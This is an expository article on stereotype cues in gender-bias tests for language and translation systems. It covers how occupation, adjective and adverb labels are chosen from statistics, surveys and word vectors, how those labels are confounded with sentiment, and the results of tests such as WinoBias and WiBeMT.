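# Gender-stereotyped occupations and adverbs as cues in tests of language systems, and their confounding with sentiment

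## What stereotype cues are and how bias tests use them

Tests for gender bias in language systems often depend on one deliberately placed word. In the English sentence "'I think I'm courageous,' I said", the speaker could be a man or a woman. A Czech translation has to specify which, because the adjective is *statečný* for a man and *statečná* for a woman, so a translation system with no other information has to guess. *WMT24 Test Suite* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2024) added a single adverb to sentences like this one. In most of the systems tested, "I said suavely" shifted the guess towards *statečný* and "I said gently" shifted it towards *statečná*, although neither adverb states a gender.

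A stereotype cue is a word that does not state a person's gender but that people associate with one. A researcher puts it in a test sentence to see whether it affects the system's output. Most tests use occupations, such as "nurse" or "mechanic". Troles and Schmid (2021), in *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, added adjectives and verbs, and found that the adjectives influenced the gender of the translation considerably and the verbs less so. "Gently" and "suavely" are manner adverbs, which describe how somebody does something, and here mostly how somebody speaks a line of dialogue.

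The makers of a word list give each word a gender label (masculine, feminine or neutral) based on their judgement about society, not on a dictionary definition. For example, "gently" has a feminine label and "suavely" has a masculine one.

Adjectives also differ in sentiment and type, and both matter for these tests. Sentiment is whether a word is favourable ("kind"), unfavourable ("cruel") or neutral ("tall"). Psychologists also use a graded version called valence, which rates words on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Type is whether a word describes appearance ("pretty") or character ("brave").

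### Grammatical gender and agreement

A language has grammatical gender when it sorts its nouns into classes and other words change form to match. In Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, those classes correspond fairly well to men and women when the noun refers to a person. Gender agreement is the masculine or feminine form that such a language requires on an adjective describing somebody. *Mean Machine Translations* (Sólmundsdóttir, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues, 2022) gives the Icelandic for "I am strong" as *Ég er sterkur* when a man is speaking and *Ég er sterk* when a woman is. English marks gender on "he" and "she" and on a few nouns, but not on "I" or "you", so first-person dialogue is useful for writing sentences that don't specify gender.

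The target language does not always force a choice of gender. Spanish *arrogante* and Czech *absurdní* can describe a man or a woman, and a translator can also replace an adjective with a phrase, such as *en forma* for "fit". Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, counted how often 21 systems produced neutral translations. When the context gave the person's gender, 39% of the Spanish translations were neutral, as were 19% of the Czech and Icelandic ones. When the researchers removed that information and left only "I" or "you", neutral wording was more appropriate, but no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than three percentage points.

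### Meaning, head count and stereotype

People who discuss these tests often confuse three different facts about a word. The first is what linguists call lexical gender, which is part of the word's meaning. "Actress" means a woman, for example, and *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) gives the examples "stuntman" and "waitress". A system that translates "actress" with a feminine noun has understood the English correctly, so the word isn't useful as a stereotype cue.

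The definition of a nurse does not include being female, as Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016) point out in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* But most nurses are women. The share is 90% in the American labour statistics that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) used for their WinoBias test in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. That figure describes one country at one time, and it would be true even if nobody had noticed it. A stereotype is a belief, here that a nurse is probably a woman.

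Psychologists measure such beliefs by asking people about them. In *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) compared the share of women that 281 English-speaking respondents had estimated for each of 422 roles with real figures, mostly from the British government. For the 205 roles with dependable figures, the correlation was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. Barbers were an exception, as respondents overestimated the share of men among them by more than 50 percentage points.

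Workforce statistics agree closely enough with people's beliefs about occupations to be a reasonable stand-in for stereotypes most of the time. Where the two differ, there is some evidence that translation systems match beliefs more closely. Hungarian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system translating into English has to choose one. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put Hungarian sentences about occupations through Google Translate. The English pronouns were closer to what people in a Hungarian survey thought about those jobs than to the workforce statistics. There are no comparable statistics for manner adverbs such as "gently", so their gender labels can only rest on association.

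The line between words that are gendered by definition and words that are gendered only by stereotype is not always clear. "Actor" once meant a man and now often means anybody who acts, but Cao and Daumé III (2019) observe in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* that it still has masculine lexical gender in some varieties of English. A test that includes such a word may penalize a system for correctly applying the word's definition.

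Human readers rely on stereotypes too. In experiments that Gygax and colleagues describe, people read that some nurses were walking through a station and then had trouble with a sentence that mentioned "the men". They had no such trouble after a sentence about musicians. A system that reacts to "nurse" is therefore doing what people ordinarily do. The reaction becomes a problem when it determines what the system writes about a particular person, especially when it overrides what the text has already made clear.

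### The tasks

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In bias tests, this means deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, because the doctor wants the help. People agree on the answer to such sentences about 95% of the time, according to Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, while coreference systems of that period often linked "her" to the nurse.

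The same sentence can test translation. A correct Spanish version needs *la doctora*, and a system that writes *el doctor* has made the doctor a man. The mistake a coreference system makes in linking a pronoun appears here in the article and the word ending. Stanovsky and colleagues also used a stereotyped adjective to counteract the stereotype of an occupation. Google Translate rendered "baker" as the masculine *el panadero*, even though the English sentence called the baker "she". Adding "pretty" before "baker" changed the output to the feminine *la panadera bonita*.

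In text generation, the third task, the researcher supplies an opening and looks at what the model writes next. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) covers 22 language models and reports that almost all of them overproduced "she" for stereotypically feminine occupations, while "he" dominated for stereotypically masculine ones. Traits can replace occupations as the cue. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) put attributes such as "over-emotional" into requests for children's stories and recorded the gender of the characters in the generated stories.

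### Two ways to read a test

How a researcher interprets the output depends on whether the test sentence has a right answer. In an ambiguous case, the full text leaves the person's gender open, as with the courageous speaker above. In a determined case, the text specifies the gender, as in "I think I'm courageous," she said. Pronouns are the most common explicit cues, but *FairQE* (2026) also counts kinship nouns such as "mother" and "uncle", and it classifies occupation nouns as ambiguous.

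In ambiguous cases neither gendered form is an error, so the researcher records how often the system picks each one. Many systems write the masculine whenever they are in doubt, so a high masculine share does not necessarily show stereotyping. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, used four systems to translate 480 ambiguous sentences like "The clever assistant finished the work". GPT-4o chose the masculine in 77% of its Greek, German and Spanish translations on average. Across the four systems, both male-dominated and neutral occupations came out masculine around nine times in ten, and only the female-dominated occupations showed much variation. A masculine "mechanic" is therefore very little evidence of stereotyping, since an occupation with no stereotype would probably have come out masculine as well. A more informative measure is how much the masculine share changes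 when a feminine cue replaces a masculine one and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

Determined cases, where the text settles the person's gender, allow a stricter test because the system's answer can be wrong. In a pro-stereotypical item, the correct answer agrees with the stereotype (a librarian whom the text calls "she"), while in an anti-stereotypical item it goes against it (a librarian whom the text calls "he"). The researcher subtracts accuracy on the anti-stereotypical set from accuracy on the pro-stereotypical set. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) did this for translation from English into Italian in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. TowerInstruct, a language model with extra training for translation, gave the person the right gender in 75.9% of the pro-stereotypical items and 49.7% of the anti-stereotypical ones, a difference of 26 points. When they tried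 ChatGPT in September 2025, it made errors of the same kind, such as translating a housekeeper whom the sentence called "he" as the feminine *la governante*.

Zhao and colleagues count a system as passing such a test if it is equally accurate on the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets. They warn that passing does not show a system to be free of bias. For example, if half the people in each set are men, a system that treats everyone as a man scores 50% on both sets. It passes without using any stereotypes about occupations, even though it gets every woman wrong. Reporting scores separately for men and women exposes this kind of bias. TowerInstruct's 75.9% was made up of 86.5% for men and 65.4% for women, so the model leaned masculine even on pro-stereotypical items.

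The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same system. A system may follow the cue whenever the text leaves gender unspecified, but still follow a pronoun whenever there is one. Many people would find that tolerable, or at least much less bad than ignoring the pronoun.

### When pleasantness looks like gender

Two properties are confounded when they vary together in the test words, so that an effect of one can be mistaken for an effect of the other. Suppose a list's feminine words are "gently", "warmly" and "sweetly", its masculine words are "gruffly", "coldly" and "rudely", and a system produces more feminine adjectives after the feminine words. The system may be reacting to the link between those words and women, or it may produce feminine forms after anything pleasant. We can't tell which from this list, because every feminine word on it is also pleasant. *Assessing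 Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) found that Google Translate mostly gave female pronouns to people described as "happy" or "kind" and male pronouns to those described as "arrogant" or "cruel". This could reflect a stereotype about women or simply a response to pleasantness. "Ashamed" also came out mostly female, which fits the second explanation badly, but a few such words are not enough to decide between the two. Adjective type can be confounded with gender in the same way, if most of the feminine words describe looks.

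Confounding threatens construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that responded to height as well as weight would have poor construct validity as a measure of weight, even if its readings were consistent. The term comes from psychology, where the thing being measured usually can't be observed directly. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) applies the idea to language technology and requires researchers to provide evidence that a measure correlates with related concepts and is distinct from nuisance properties. Sentiment is one such nuisance property for a list of stereotype cues.

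### The harm at stake

The most direct harm is misgendering, or referring to a person as the wrong gender. Cao and Daumé III stress that it can hurt both transgender people and others, and can have practical consequences. They describe résumé-reading software that misses part of a candidate's work experience because the candidate has transitioned and now uses different pronouns. Researchers call missing out on a job or service in this way an allocative harm. The other main kind is representational harm. For example, translations that keep turning doctors into men give a false picture of who doctors are, even if no doctor ever reads them.

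Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured one allocative harm. They had 88 people correct Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German so that it referred to a woman in some sentences and to a man in others. No participant saw the same output twice. On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long as the masculine ones and needed about four times as much editing. In a typical batch of 250 sentences, 221 needed some correction to refer to a woman and 64 to refer to a man. A woman who translates her own biography with such a tool has to spend time fixing its errors or pay somebody else to fix them. Much of the extra work probably comes from the tool's use of the masculine by default, which Savoldi and colleagues also see in their data. Their experiment was not designed to measure how much stereotypes add.

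Most tests count only masculine and feminine forms, so they provide little information about people who are neither men nor women. Dawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which misgendering by language technology was particularly harmful to non-binary people. None of the 22 models in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* produced a newer pronoun such as "xe" unless the prompt contained one.

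## Choosing occupation words and labelling them by gender

Most stereotype cues are occupations, and whoever makes a test has to decide which occupations count as masculine and which as feminine. Researchers usually look up the share of women in each job, ask people what they believe about the job, or compute a score from the word's use in texts. All three methods label nurses as feminine and carpenters as masculine, but their labels differ for accountants, bakers and clerks. For those words, the choice of method can determine which answers a test counts as stereotyped.

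### Labour statistics

Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias around 40 occupations. They labelled an occupation masculine if most of its workers were men and feminine if most were women, using figures from the 2017 Current Population Survey, a US government survey of workers. Each label covered 20 occupations, and the share of women ranged from 2% for carpenters to 95% for secretaries.

The labels are less convincing in the middle of this list than at its ends. Salespeople are 48% women, so "salesperson" is labelled masculine, and designers are 54% women, so "designer" is labelled feminine. Salesperson therefore shares a label with carpenter, which is 46 percentage points away, but not with designer, which is six points away. Six of the 40 occupations are between 40% and 60% women: analyst, manager, supervisor, salesperson, editor and designer. Every occupation appears equally often in WinoBias,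 as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out, so "salesperson" affects a system's score as much as "carpenter" does.

The 50% line is also a choice. Garnham and colleagues cite 47% as women's share of the British workforce. If "feminine" meant that a job has a higher share of women than the workforce as a whole, the line would be at 47%, and salesperson would move to the feminine side.

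Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, made a similar test called Winogender at about the same time. Critics later found defects in its sentences, which are separate from its occupation list. The list has 60 one-word occupations, 57 of them from earlier work on word vectors, with the percentage of women in each from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The researchers mostly used these percentages without a cut-off. They measured how much more readily a system linked each occupation to "she" than to "he", then correlated that preference with the percentage of women. They used a cut-off, also 50%, to pick out what they called "gotcha" sentences, where the correct answer goes against the occupation's majority gender.

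Managers are 38.5% women in Winogender and 43% in WinoBias. The difference may come from the year of the data or from which kinds of manager each team counted. It is slightly larger than the gap between salesperson and editor, which have opposite labels in WinoBias. The label of an occupation near the dividing line between labels can therefore depend on details of data collection unrelated to stereotypes.

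Looking up a job is hard because official categories don't match ordinary words. When Garnham and colleagues searched the British classification for "manager", they found it in 1,336 job descriptions spread over 121 codes. "Author" fell partly into a category with translators and partly into one with programmers. The researchers marked a figure as questionable if the category was too broad or the word matched more than ten codes. People's estimates closely matched the dependable figures, but their correlation with the questionable ones was only 0.27. *VisoGender* (2023), a test that uses images, averages the figures where an occupation covers several US categories and reports how much those categories vary.

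Small occupations are also difficult to label. The British source listed 6,305 male shoemakers but omitted the number of women because it was too small to estimate reliably. Treating the missing number as zero would make the occupation all male, but Garnham and colleagues calculated that as many as 43% of shoemakers could be women.

### Asking people

A survey measures the belief itself, so it is closer to what "stereotype" means. For *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns in Czech, English, French*, and four other languages (Misersky, Gygax and colleagues, 2013), 1,408 students across the seven languages estimated the share of women in up to 422 roles, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The instructions were to estimate the proportions as they really are, not as they ought to be. A role's score is its average estimate, which was 74% for nurses in English. Garnham and colleagues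 later compared the English estimates with British statistics.

The way a question is presented can affect people's estimates. In French or Czech, showing only the masculine form of a noun can make people think of more men, so the researchers showed the masculine and feminine forms together. They also reversed the scale for half the respondents. In English, the average estimate was two points higher when "100% women" was on the left. Reversing the scale barely changed the order of the roles, but two points are enough to move a word like "salesperson" (49%) across a 50% line.

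People also avoid the ends of the scale. Among the 290 English roles that Garnham and colleagues could match with statistics, the average estimates ran from 15% to 84%, while the real figures ran from 0% to 100%. Carpenters, 2% of whom are women in the American statistics, got an average estimate of 25%. The same percentage therefore means different things in the two sources. A rule that admits only occupations with at least 80% women would keep "nurse" under the American statistics but drop it under the English estimates.

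In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) asked ten American crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. An occupation's score, from 0 to 10, was the number of workers who saw a stereotype. The researchers asked about stereotypes rather than the workers' own associations, partly because people may be more comfortable describing their culture than admitting their biases.

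Someone may know that many doctors are women and still recognise "doctor" as a stereotypically male job, so an estimate of a job's gender split may not match a judgement about its stereotype. The crowd question measures the stereotype more directly, but its score shows how many people see a stereotype, not how strong they think it is. With ten judges, one person's answer changes the score by a tenth of the scale.

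### Scores from word vectors

The obvious way to score an occupation's gender from text is to count its male and female mentions. Rudinger and colleagues had such counts from 85 gigabytes of web news, in which only 5.18% of the mentions of "manager" were female. Across their occupations, the counts correlated with the employment figures at 0.67 but gave consistently lower percentages for women. Counts can also mislead because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and a simple count of such pairs would score "nurse" as more male than "quarterback".

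Word vectors partly get around this. A program reads a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers, its vector, so that words used in similar surroundings end up close together. "Nurse" can then be close to "she" even if the two rarely stand side by side. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, scored occupations in this way:

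1. Take a list of words for men ("he", "father", "uncle") and average their vectors. Call the result **m**.
2. Do the same with a list of words for women ("she", "mother", "aunt"). Call the result **f**.
3. Take the vector **w** of the occupation and measure its straight-line distance to **m** and to **f**.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first.

score(w) = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

A positive score means that the occupation is closer to the words for women, and a score of zero means that it is equally distant from **m** and **f**. For a list of occupations, Garg and colleagues add up the scores. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose that **m** is (1, 0), **f** is (0, 1) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The distance from "nurse" to **m** is √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89 and its distance to **f** is √(0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.63, so its score is +0.26. If "carpenter"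 is (0.96, 0.28), the distances are 0.28 and 1.20 and the score is −0.92. Real scores are much closer to zero. In the historical American texts that Garg and colleagues studied, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation with about 12% women.

The formula makes little difference. Garg and colleagues got nearly identical results for occupations when they replaced distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The correlation was 0.998 in vectors from Google News. The choice of text matters somewhat more. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations by how far their vectors lean from "he" towards "she", once with vectors from Google News and once with vectors that a different program made from web pages. The two rankings correlated at 0.81.

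This method's effect on a list is clearest at the extremes. In the Google News vectors, the five occupations closest to "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite. The five closest to "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher and captain. Employment statistics would have put carpenters, mechanics and construction workers on the male list instead. "Protégé" isn't a particular job, so someone still has to check the words by hand.

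Labelling words from text also risks making the test circular, because language systems learn from the same kinds of text as word vectors. If a system follows the labels, this may partly reflect the similarity between the texts used to train the system and to make the labels. The Winogender results give some idea of how much this can matter. The preferences of a rule-based system that used the news counts directly correlated at 0.87 with those counts and at 0.55 with employment figures.

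### Where the sources disagree

Garg and colleagues compared all three sources. Their vector scores correlated at about 0.68 with the share of women in each occupation in 2015, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the percentage scale. For the occupations that also had crowd scores from Bolukbasi and colleagues, the vector scores correlated at about 0.81 with the crowd scores and 0.64 with the statistics.

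They then put the crowd scores and the workforce statistics into a single regression, which estimates what each adds once the other is known. The crowd scores still predicted the vector scores, while the statistics added nothing detectable. This fits Farkas and Németh's finding that Google Translate's pronouns, when translating from Hungarian, followed opinion more closely than workforce statistics. The result is reasonable evidence that text reflects beliefs about jobs beyond what the statistics explain, but with only about 40 occupations, the regression could have missed a small effect of the statistics. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also found a weaker correlation of 0.51 between vector and crowd scores, using their own vector score and a longer list of occupations.

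Even when two measures correlate highly, an individual word can count as female under one and male under the other. The table compares the American statistics in WinoBias with the average estimates that Misersky and colleagues collected in English and Czech. All figures are percentages of women.

| Occupation | US statistics | English estimate | Czech estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 2 | 25 | 10 |
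| Cook | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| Salesperson | 48 | 49 | 76 |
| Editor | 52 | 47 | 49 |
| Designer | 54 | 53 | 61 |
| Accountant | 61 | 37 | 72 |
| Baker | 65 | 49 | 54 |
| Clerk | 72 | 42 | 69 |
| Nurse | 90 | 74 | 86 |

With a cut-off at 50%, editors, accountants, bakers and clerks are feminine by the American statistics and masculine by the English estimates. The estimates for editors and bakers are so close to 50% that "neutral" would describe them better. The two sources clearly disagree on accountants and clerks, by 24 and 30 points. Some of the difference may be between countries, because the English-speaking respondents were students at a British university, and "clerk" may not refer to the same job in both countries.

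Such reversals can make a system look less biased than it is. Suppose a system has learned to associate accountants with men, and so does better on sentences with a male accountant. WinoBias counts "accountant" as feminine, so it labels those sentences anti-stereotypical. The system's better performance on them then narrows the gap between its scores on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

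Garnham and colleagues found seven English roles for which people's estimates differed from the statistics by more than 50 points: barber, tailor, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. People overestimated the share of men in all seven. This is weak evidence that male stereotypes are especially persistent, because the researchers considered the statistics questionable for every role except barber. A large gap can arise when a role is matched to an official category that doesn't fit it, and this may be true even of barber if its category includes hairdressers.

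### Double meanings, other languages and other years

A gender label applies to one sense of a word, but a test sentence may suggest another. Garg and colleagues left "conductor" out of their regressions because it can mean someone who works on a train or someone who leads an orchestra, and "smith" because it is also a common surname. WinoBias includes "sewer", meaning a person who sews, which is spelled the same as the word for a drain. If a translation system chooses the drain sense, its error is not about gender.

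Shortening an official job title can cause the same problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) lists "pathologist" among its ten most feminine occupations, probably because the American statistics have a category for speech-language pathologists. Many readers will instead think of a doctor who examines tissue, and the figures for speech-language pathologists don't support labelling that occupation feminine.

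Tests of other languages often use American labels. For example, WinoMT, the translation test by Stanovsky and colleagues, reuses the sentences of WinoBias and Winogender. The ranking of occupations by gender stereotype generally carries over well. Average estimates for any two of the seven languages that Misersky and colleagues studied correlated at 0.86 or more, and Czech and Slovak reached 0.96. *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns* (2023) adds ratings from Chinese, Finnish and Russian students, so people making lists in those languages don't have to borrow American figures either.

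Gender labels for individual words carry over less reliably between languages. The estimated share of women among janitors was 27% in English and 65% in Italian, and for postmen it was 25% in English and 69% in Czech. Sometimes the vocabulary differs. Czech *účetní* covers both accountants and bookkeepers, and Slovak uses one word for tailors and dressmakers, who are 84% women by the Slovak estimates, against 32% for English "tailors". Words with two meanings can also cause more labelling errors in one language than in another. Train conductors and orchestra conductors are both masculine by the English estimates, at 25% and 31% women, but the Slovak figures are 61% and 16%, so a single label for "conductor" would be wrong for one of them in Slovak.

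In a translation test, it isn't obvious whose stereotype should count. English speakers see "salesperson" as close to neutral, but Czech speakers see the Czech noun as strongly feminine, and a system may have learned from texts in both languages. If it writes a feminine form, the researcher can't attribute this to the English cue without checking the Czech word. Occupations with similar ratings in both languages are the safest choice.

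Labels can also become outdated. Garg and colleagues used existing word vectors trained on texts from separate decades of the twentieth century. They found that, on average, occupations moved closer to the words for women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as the share of women in those jobs rose. The WinoBias statistics describe 2017, and Misersky and colleagues published their ratings in 2013. Carpentry and nursing are unlikely to have changed majority gender since then, but an occupation at 48% or 52% could easily have done so. Anybody who reuses the list should therefore look up the current figure and record its year. An updated label won't necessarily predict what a system has learned any better, because the system's training text may be older than the latest statistics.

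### Groups or scores, extremes or the full range

A list-maker can keep the collected figures as continuous scores or use them to sort occupations into groups. Using two groups makes the result easy to report as a single difference in accuracy, but it discards differences within each group, such as that between a salesperson and a carpenter. Continuous scores keep those differences and allow a more demanding check of whether a system's preference for "she" rises steadily with the share of women.

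Scores require a choice of scale, however. Garg and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of women. On that scale, carpenters (2%) and drivers (6%) are 1.14 apart, while salespeople (48%) and designers (54%) are 0.24 apart. In percentage points, the second pair is further apart. Either scale is acceptable, but the choice affects the correlation a researcher reports.

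The other decision is whether to keep occupations with a more even gender split. George and colleagues used only the ten occupations with the most women and the ten with the most men. A milder option would be to drop only the six WinoBias occupations in which 40% to 60% of workers are women. This would remove the doubtful labels and widen the gap between the groups, lowering the average share of women from 25% to 20% in the masculine group and raising it from 76% to 79% in the feminine group. But a shorter list gives each word more influence over the result, and the most extreme jobs may also differ in other ways, such as status. A strong reaction to "carpenter" and "nurse" is also weak evidence of how a system treats the many occupations in between.

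Words in the middle can also serve as a neutral group, which shows how often a system defaults to the masculine when it has no stereotype to follow. To identify such words, Misersky and colleagues suggest checking whether the average estimate differs reliably from 50%. For salespeople in English, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so there's no good reason to give the word a gender. For accountants it runs from about 35% to 39%, which is clearly masculine. But the test also counts editors as masculine, because their interval ends just below 50%, even though the average estimate is only three points from the middle. Requiring a minimum distance from 50%, say ten points, would keep such words in the neutral group.

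For most purposes, it seems best to keep the continuous scores, choose occupations from the whole range, and group them only for the main result, with a neutral group in the middle. An occupation such as "accountant", which employment statistics and popular beliefs place on opposite sides, is better left out of the masculine and feminine groups. It can still be useful in a separate comparison, because it is one of the few words that can show whether a system follows the statistics or the stereotype.

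## Choosing adverbs and adjectives and checking that they act as labelled

No official statistics exist for words like "gently". List-makers can instead use psychologists' surveys about personality traits, counts of how writers describe men and women, word vectors, or their own judgement. The surveys and counts mostly cover adjectives and verbs, so anyone who wants adverbs has to adapt them.

### Trait ratings from psychology

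Psychologists have often used the Adjective Check List, a standard set of 300 adjectives for describing people. When 50 male and 50 female college students sorted these words in the 1970s, at least 75% of both sexes agreed that 33 adjectives were male and 30 were female. Lowering the threshold to 60% with the same answers nearly tripled the list, to 98 male and 83 female adjectives. Williams et al. describe a later survey in which students in each of 25 countries judged the 300 adjectives or translations of them, so comparable labels also exist in languages other than English.

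In *Current gender stereotypes and their evaluative content*, Hosoda and Stone (2000) had 173 undergraduates rate 300 attributes and 57 other people judge how favourable each one was. The content of the stereotypes seemed to have changed little over the years, but the students used more unfavourable attributes to describe men than women. George and colleagues later used the study's key traits to test word vectors. Their feminine list was "affectionate", "sensitive", "appreciative", "sentimental", "sympathetic", "nagging", "fussy" and "emotional". Their masculine list was "handsome", "aggressive", "tough", "courageous", "strong", "forceful", "arrogant", "egotistical", "boastful" and "dominant".

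In vectors trained on web text, the masculine adjectives were closer to male-dominated occupations and the feminine adjectives to female-dominated ones. The median effect size was 1.14 (the maximum is 2). This is some evidence that the students' answers also reflect how people write.

Bem (1974) instead classed a trait as feminine if judges considered it more desirable in American society for a woman than for a man. "Soft spoken", "tender" and "warm" qualified, and all three can easily describe a way of speaking. But "conceited" is one of Bem's neutral items, whereas Hosoda and Stone's masculine traits include "arrogant" and "egotistical". Both results can be right, because people may dislike conceit equally in men and women and still expect it more from men. A stereotype cue depends on what people expect, so ratings of desirability are a less suitable source of labels.

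Even a good rating of a trait such as "tender" describes a person's general character, whereas "tenderly" describes how someone spoke one line. A harsh person can still say something tenderly, so the adjective's label needs checking before it is used for the adverb, though it is a reasonable first guess.

### Counts from fiction

Novels contain a lot of dialogue, so they resemble the sentences in the 2024 test suite more than personality surveys do. Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016), in *Shirtless and Dangerous*, analysed 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the website Wattpad. A program picked out each verb whose subject was "he" or "she", and adjectives describing male or female characters. The researchers grouped the 2,000 most common words into stereotypes such as "dominant" or "submissive" by asking three crowd workers how strongly each word related to each category, and kept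 the word if most of them saw a connection.

"Cocky" described male characters about seven times as often as female ones, adjusted for how often each gender appeared. The ratio was 2.6 for "smug" and 1.4 for "rude". These ratios suggest that "cockily", "smugly" and "rudely" are masculine adverbs, but that "cockily" is a much stronger cue than "rudely".

Fast and colleagues didn't count adverbs. In their example, the program recorded "she ruined him utterly" as "she ruins". The same method would work for manner adverbs if the program kept the word after "he said" or "she said". The counts would still need adjusting for how often male and female characters act, because male characters performed 25 million of the 42 million actions in the data. If "he said" occurs 25,000 times and "she said" 17,000 times, and a certain adverb follows each 100 times, the adverb accompanies 0.40% of the men's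 lines and 0.59% of the women's. It therefore leans feminine, even though the raw counts are equal.

Speech verbs, like adverbs, can hint at how a character spoke, as in "blurted out" and "said angrily" (Bruti, 2020). In *Men Shout, and Women Scream*, Blatt (2017) found that men in novels shout and women scream, and that men mutter while women mumble, whether the author is a man or a woman. Shouting is about as loud as screaming, and muttering is about as quiet as mumbling, so a list-maker can't simply label loud adverbs masculine and quiet ones feminine.

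Counts should cover many authors, because a count based on one novelist could make a single character's habit look like a gender pattern. According to the University of Birmingham's CLiC Dickens project, many of Dickens's speech verbs go with either male or female characters, but he also used specific verbs regularly for certain characters.

### WiBeMT: from 4,762 adjectives to 20

WiBeMT, Troles and Schmid's test of English-to-German translation, has the best-documented list made from word vectors. They took adjectives from a website of primary-school teaching materials and from Garg and colleagues' work, and were able to rank 4,762 of them.

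They used four sets of word vectors that other researchers had trained on different collections of text. In each set, they measured how much more similar each adjective was to "he" than to "she", then repeated the comparison with 108 masculine words, such as "uncle", and 95 feminine words, such as "mother". This gave eight scores for each adjective. They rescaled each of the eight to run from −1 for the lowest-scoring word to 1 for the highest, so that no one set would dominate, and combined them into a total. A negative total means the adjective is feminine, and a positive total means it is masculine. To check the method, they scored 99 occupations the same way and found that the scores correlated strongly with the share of women in each job.

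The median adjective scored 0.189, on the masculine side of zero, but the rescaling can produce such a result even if most adjectives are not masculine. If the raw scores run from −0.3 to 0.2, for example, a word with a raw score of zero, equally similar to "he" and "she", is three fifths of the way up that range and gets 0.2 on the new scale. Neutral words get positive scores whenever the most feminine words are more extreme than the most masculine ones. Zero on this scale is therefore a poor dividing line, and an adjective that scores 0.1 is more feminine than the median adjective even though its score is positive.

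Troles and Schmid avoided this problem by using only the ends of the ranking. They started from the most feminine and the most masculine adjective and worked inwards, keeping words that made sense in front of an occupation until they had ten of each. They rejected "satin", "luminous" and "topographical", which don't describe people, and "pregnant", which applies only to people with a uterus. These were the words they kept:

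- Feminine: sassy, perky, brunette, blonde, lovely, vivacious, saucy, bubbly, alluring, married.
- Masculine: grizzled, affable, jovial, suave, debonair, wiry, rascally, arrogant, shifty, eminent.

Some of these choices are debatable. "Brunette" and "blonde" have French feminine endings, and many writers use these spellings only for women, so the words are close to being explicitly gendered. "Affable" is labelled masculine here, but Bem's neutral items include "friendly", a near-synonym. "Arrogant" has the best support, since Hosoda and Stone also list it as a masculine trait, and Fast and colleagues found arrogant words more often with male characters.

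The two lists also differ in strength. The feminine adjectives scored between −0.600 and −0.205 and the masculine ones between 0.480 and 0.654. The feminine words are 2.8 to 5.6 standard deviations from the median, and the masculine words only 2.0 to 3.3. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If a system reacts more to the feminine list, it may be because the words on that list are more unusual.

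### The surprise in the results

Troles and Schmid put each of the 20 adjectives into the 3,168 sentences of WinoBias, in front of the occupation the pronoun refers to. In "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty", for example, the developer might become "eminent" or "brunette". In July 2020, they translated all the sentences into German with DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate. They expected feminine adjectives to produce more feminine nouns than the original sentences did, and masculine adjectives to produce fewer. The table gives the percentage of feminine nouns among translations with a masculine or feminine noun.

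| System | No adjective | Feminine adjectives | Masculine adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 41.7 | 49.5 | 44.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 35.8 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| Google Translate | 33.2 | 40.1 | 37.9 |

The feminine adjectives made the translations more feminine, as expected, but so did the masculine adjectives, in all three systems. Describing a developer as "eminent" or "arrogant" made a feminine translation more likely than using no adjective.

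Half of these sentences have a feminine pronoun, so a perfect system would score about 50%. All three systems used too many masculine nouns, and adding an adjective of either kind moved them closer to 50%. DeepL's accuracy for women rose from 78% without an adjective to 84% with a masculine adjective and 90% with a feminine one. Its accuracy for men fell from 94% without an adjective to 93% with a masculine one and 89% with a feminine one.

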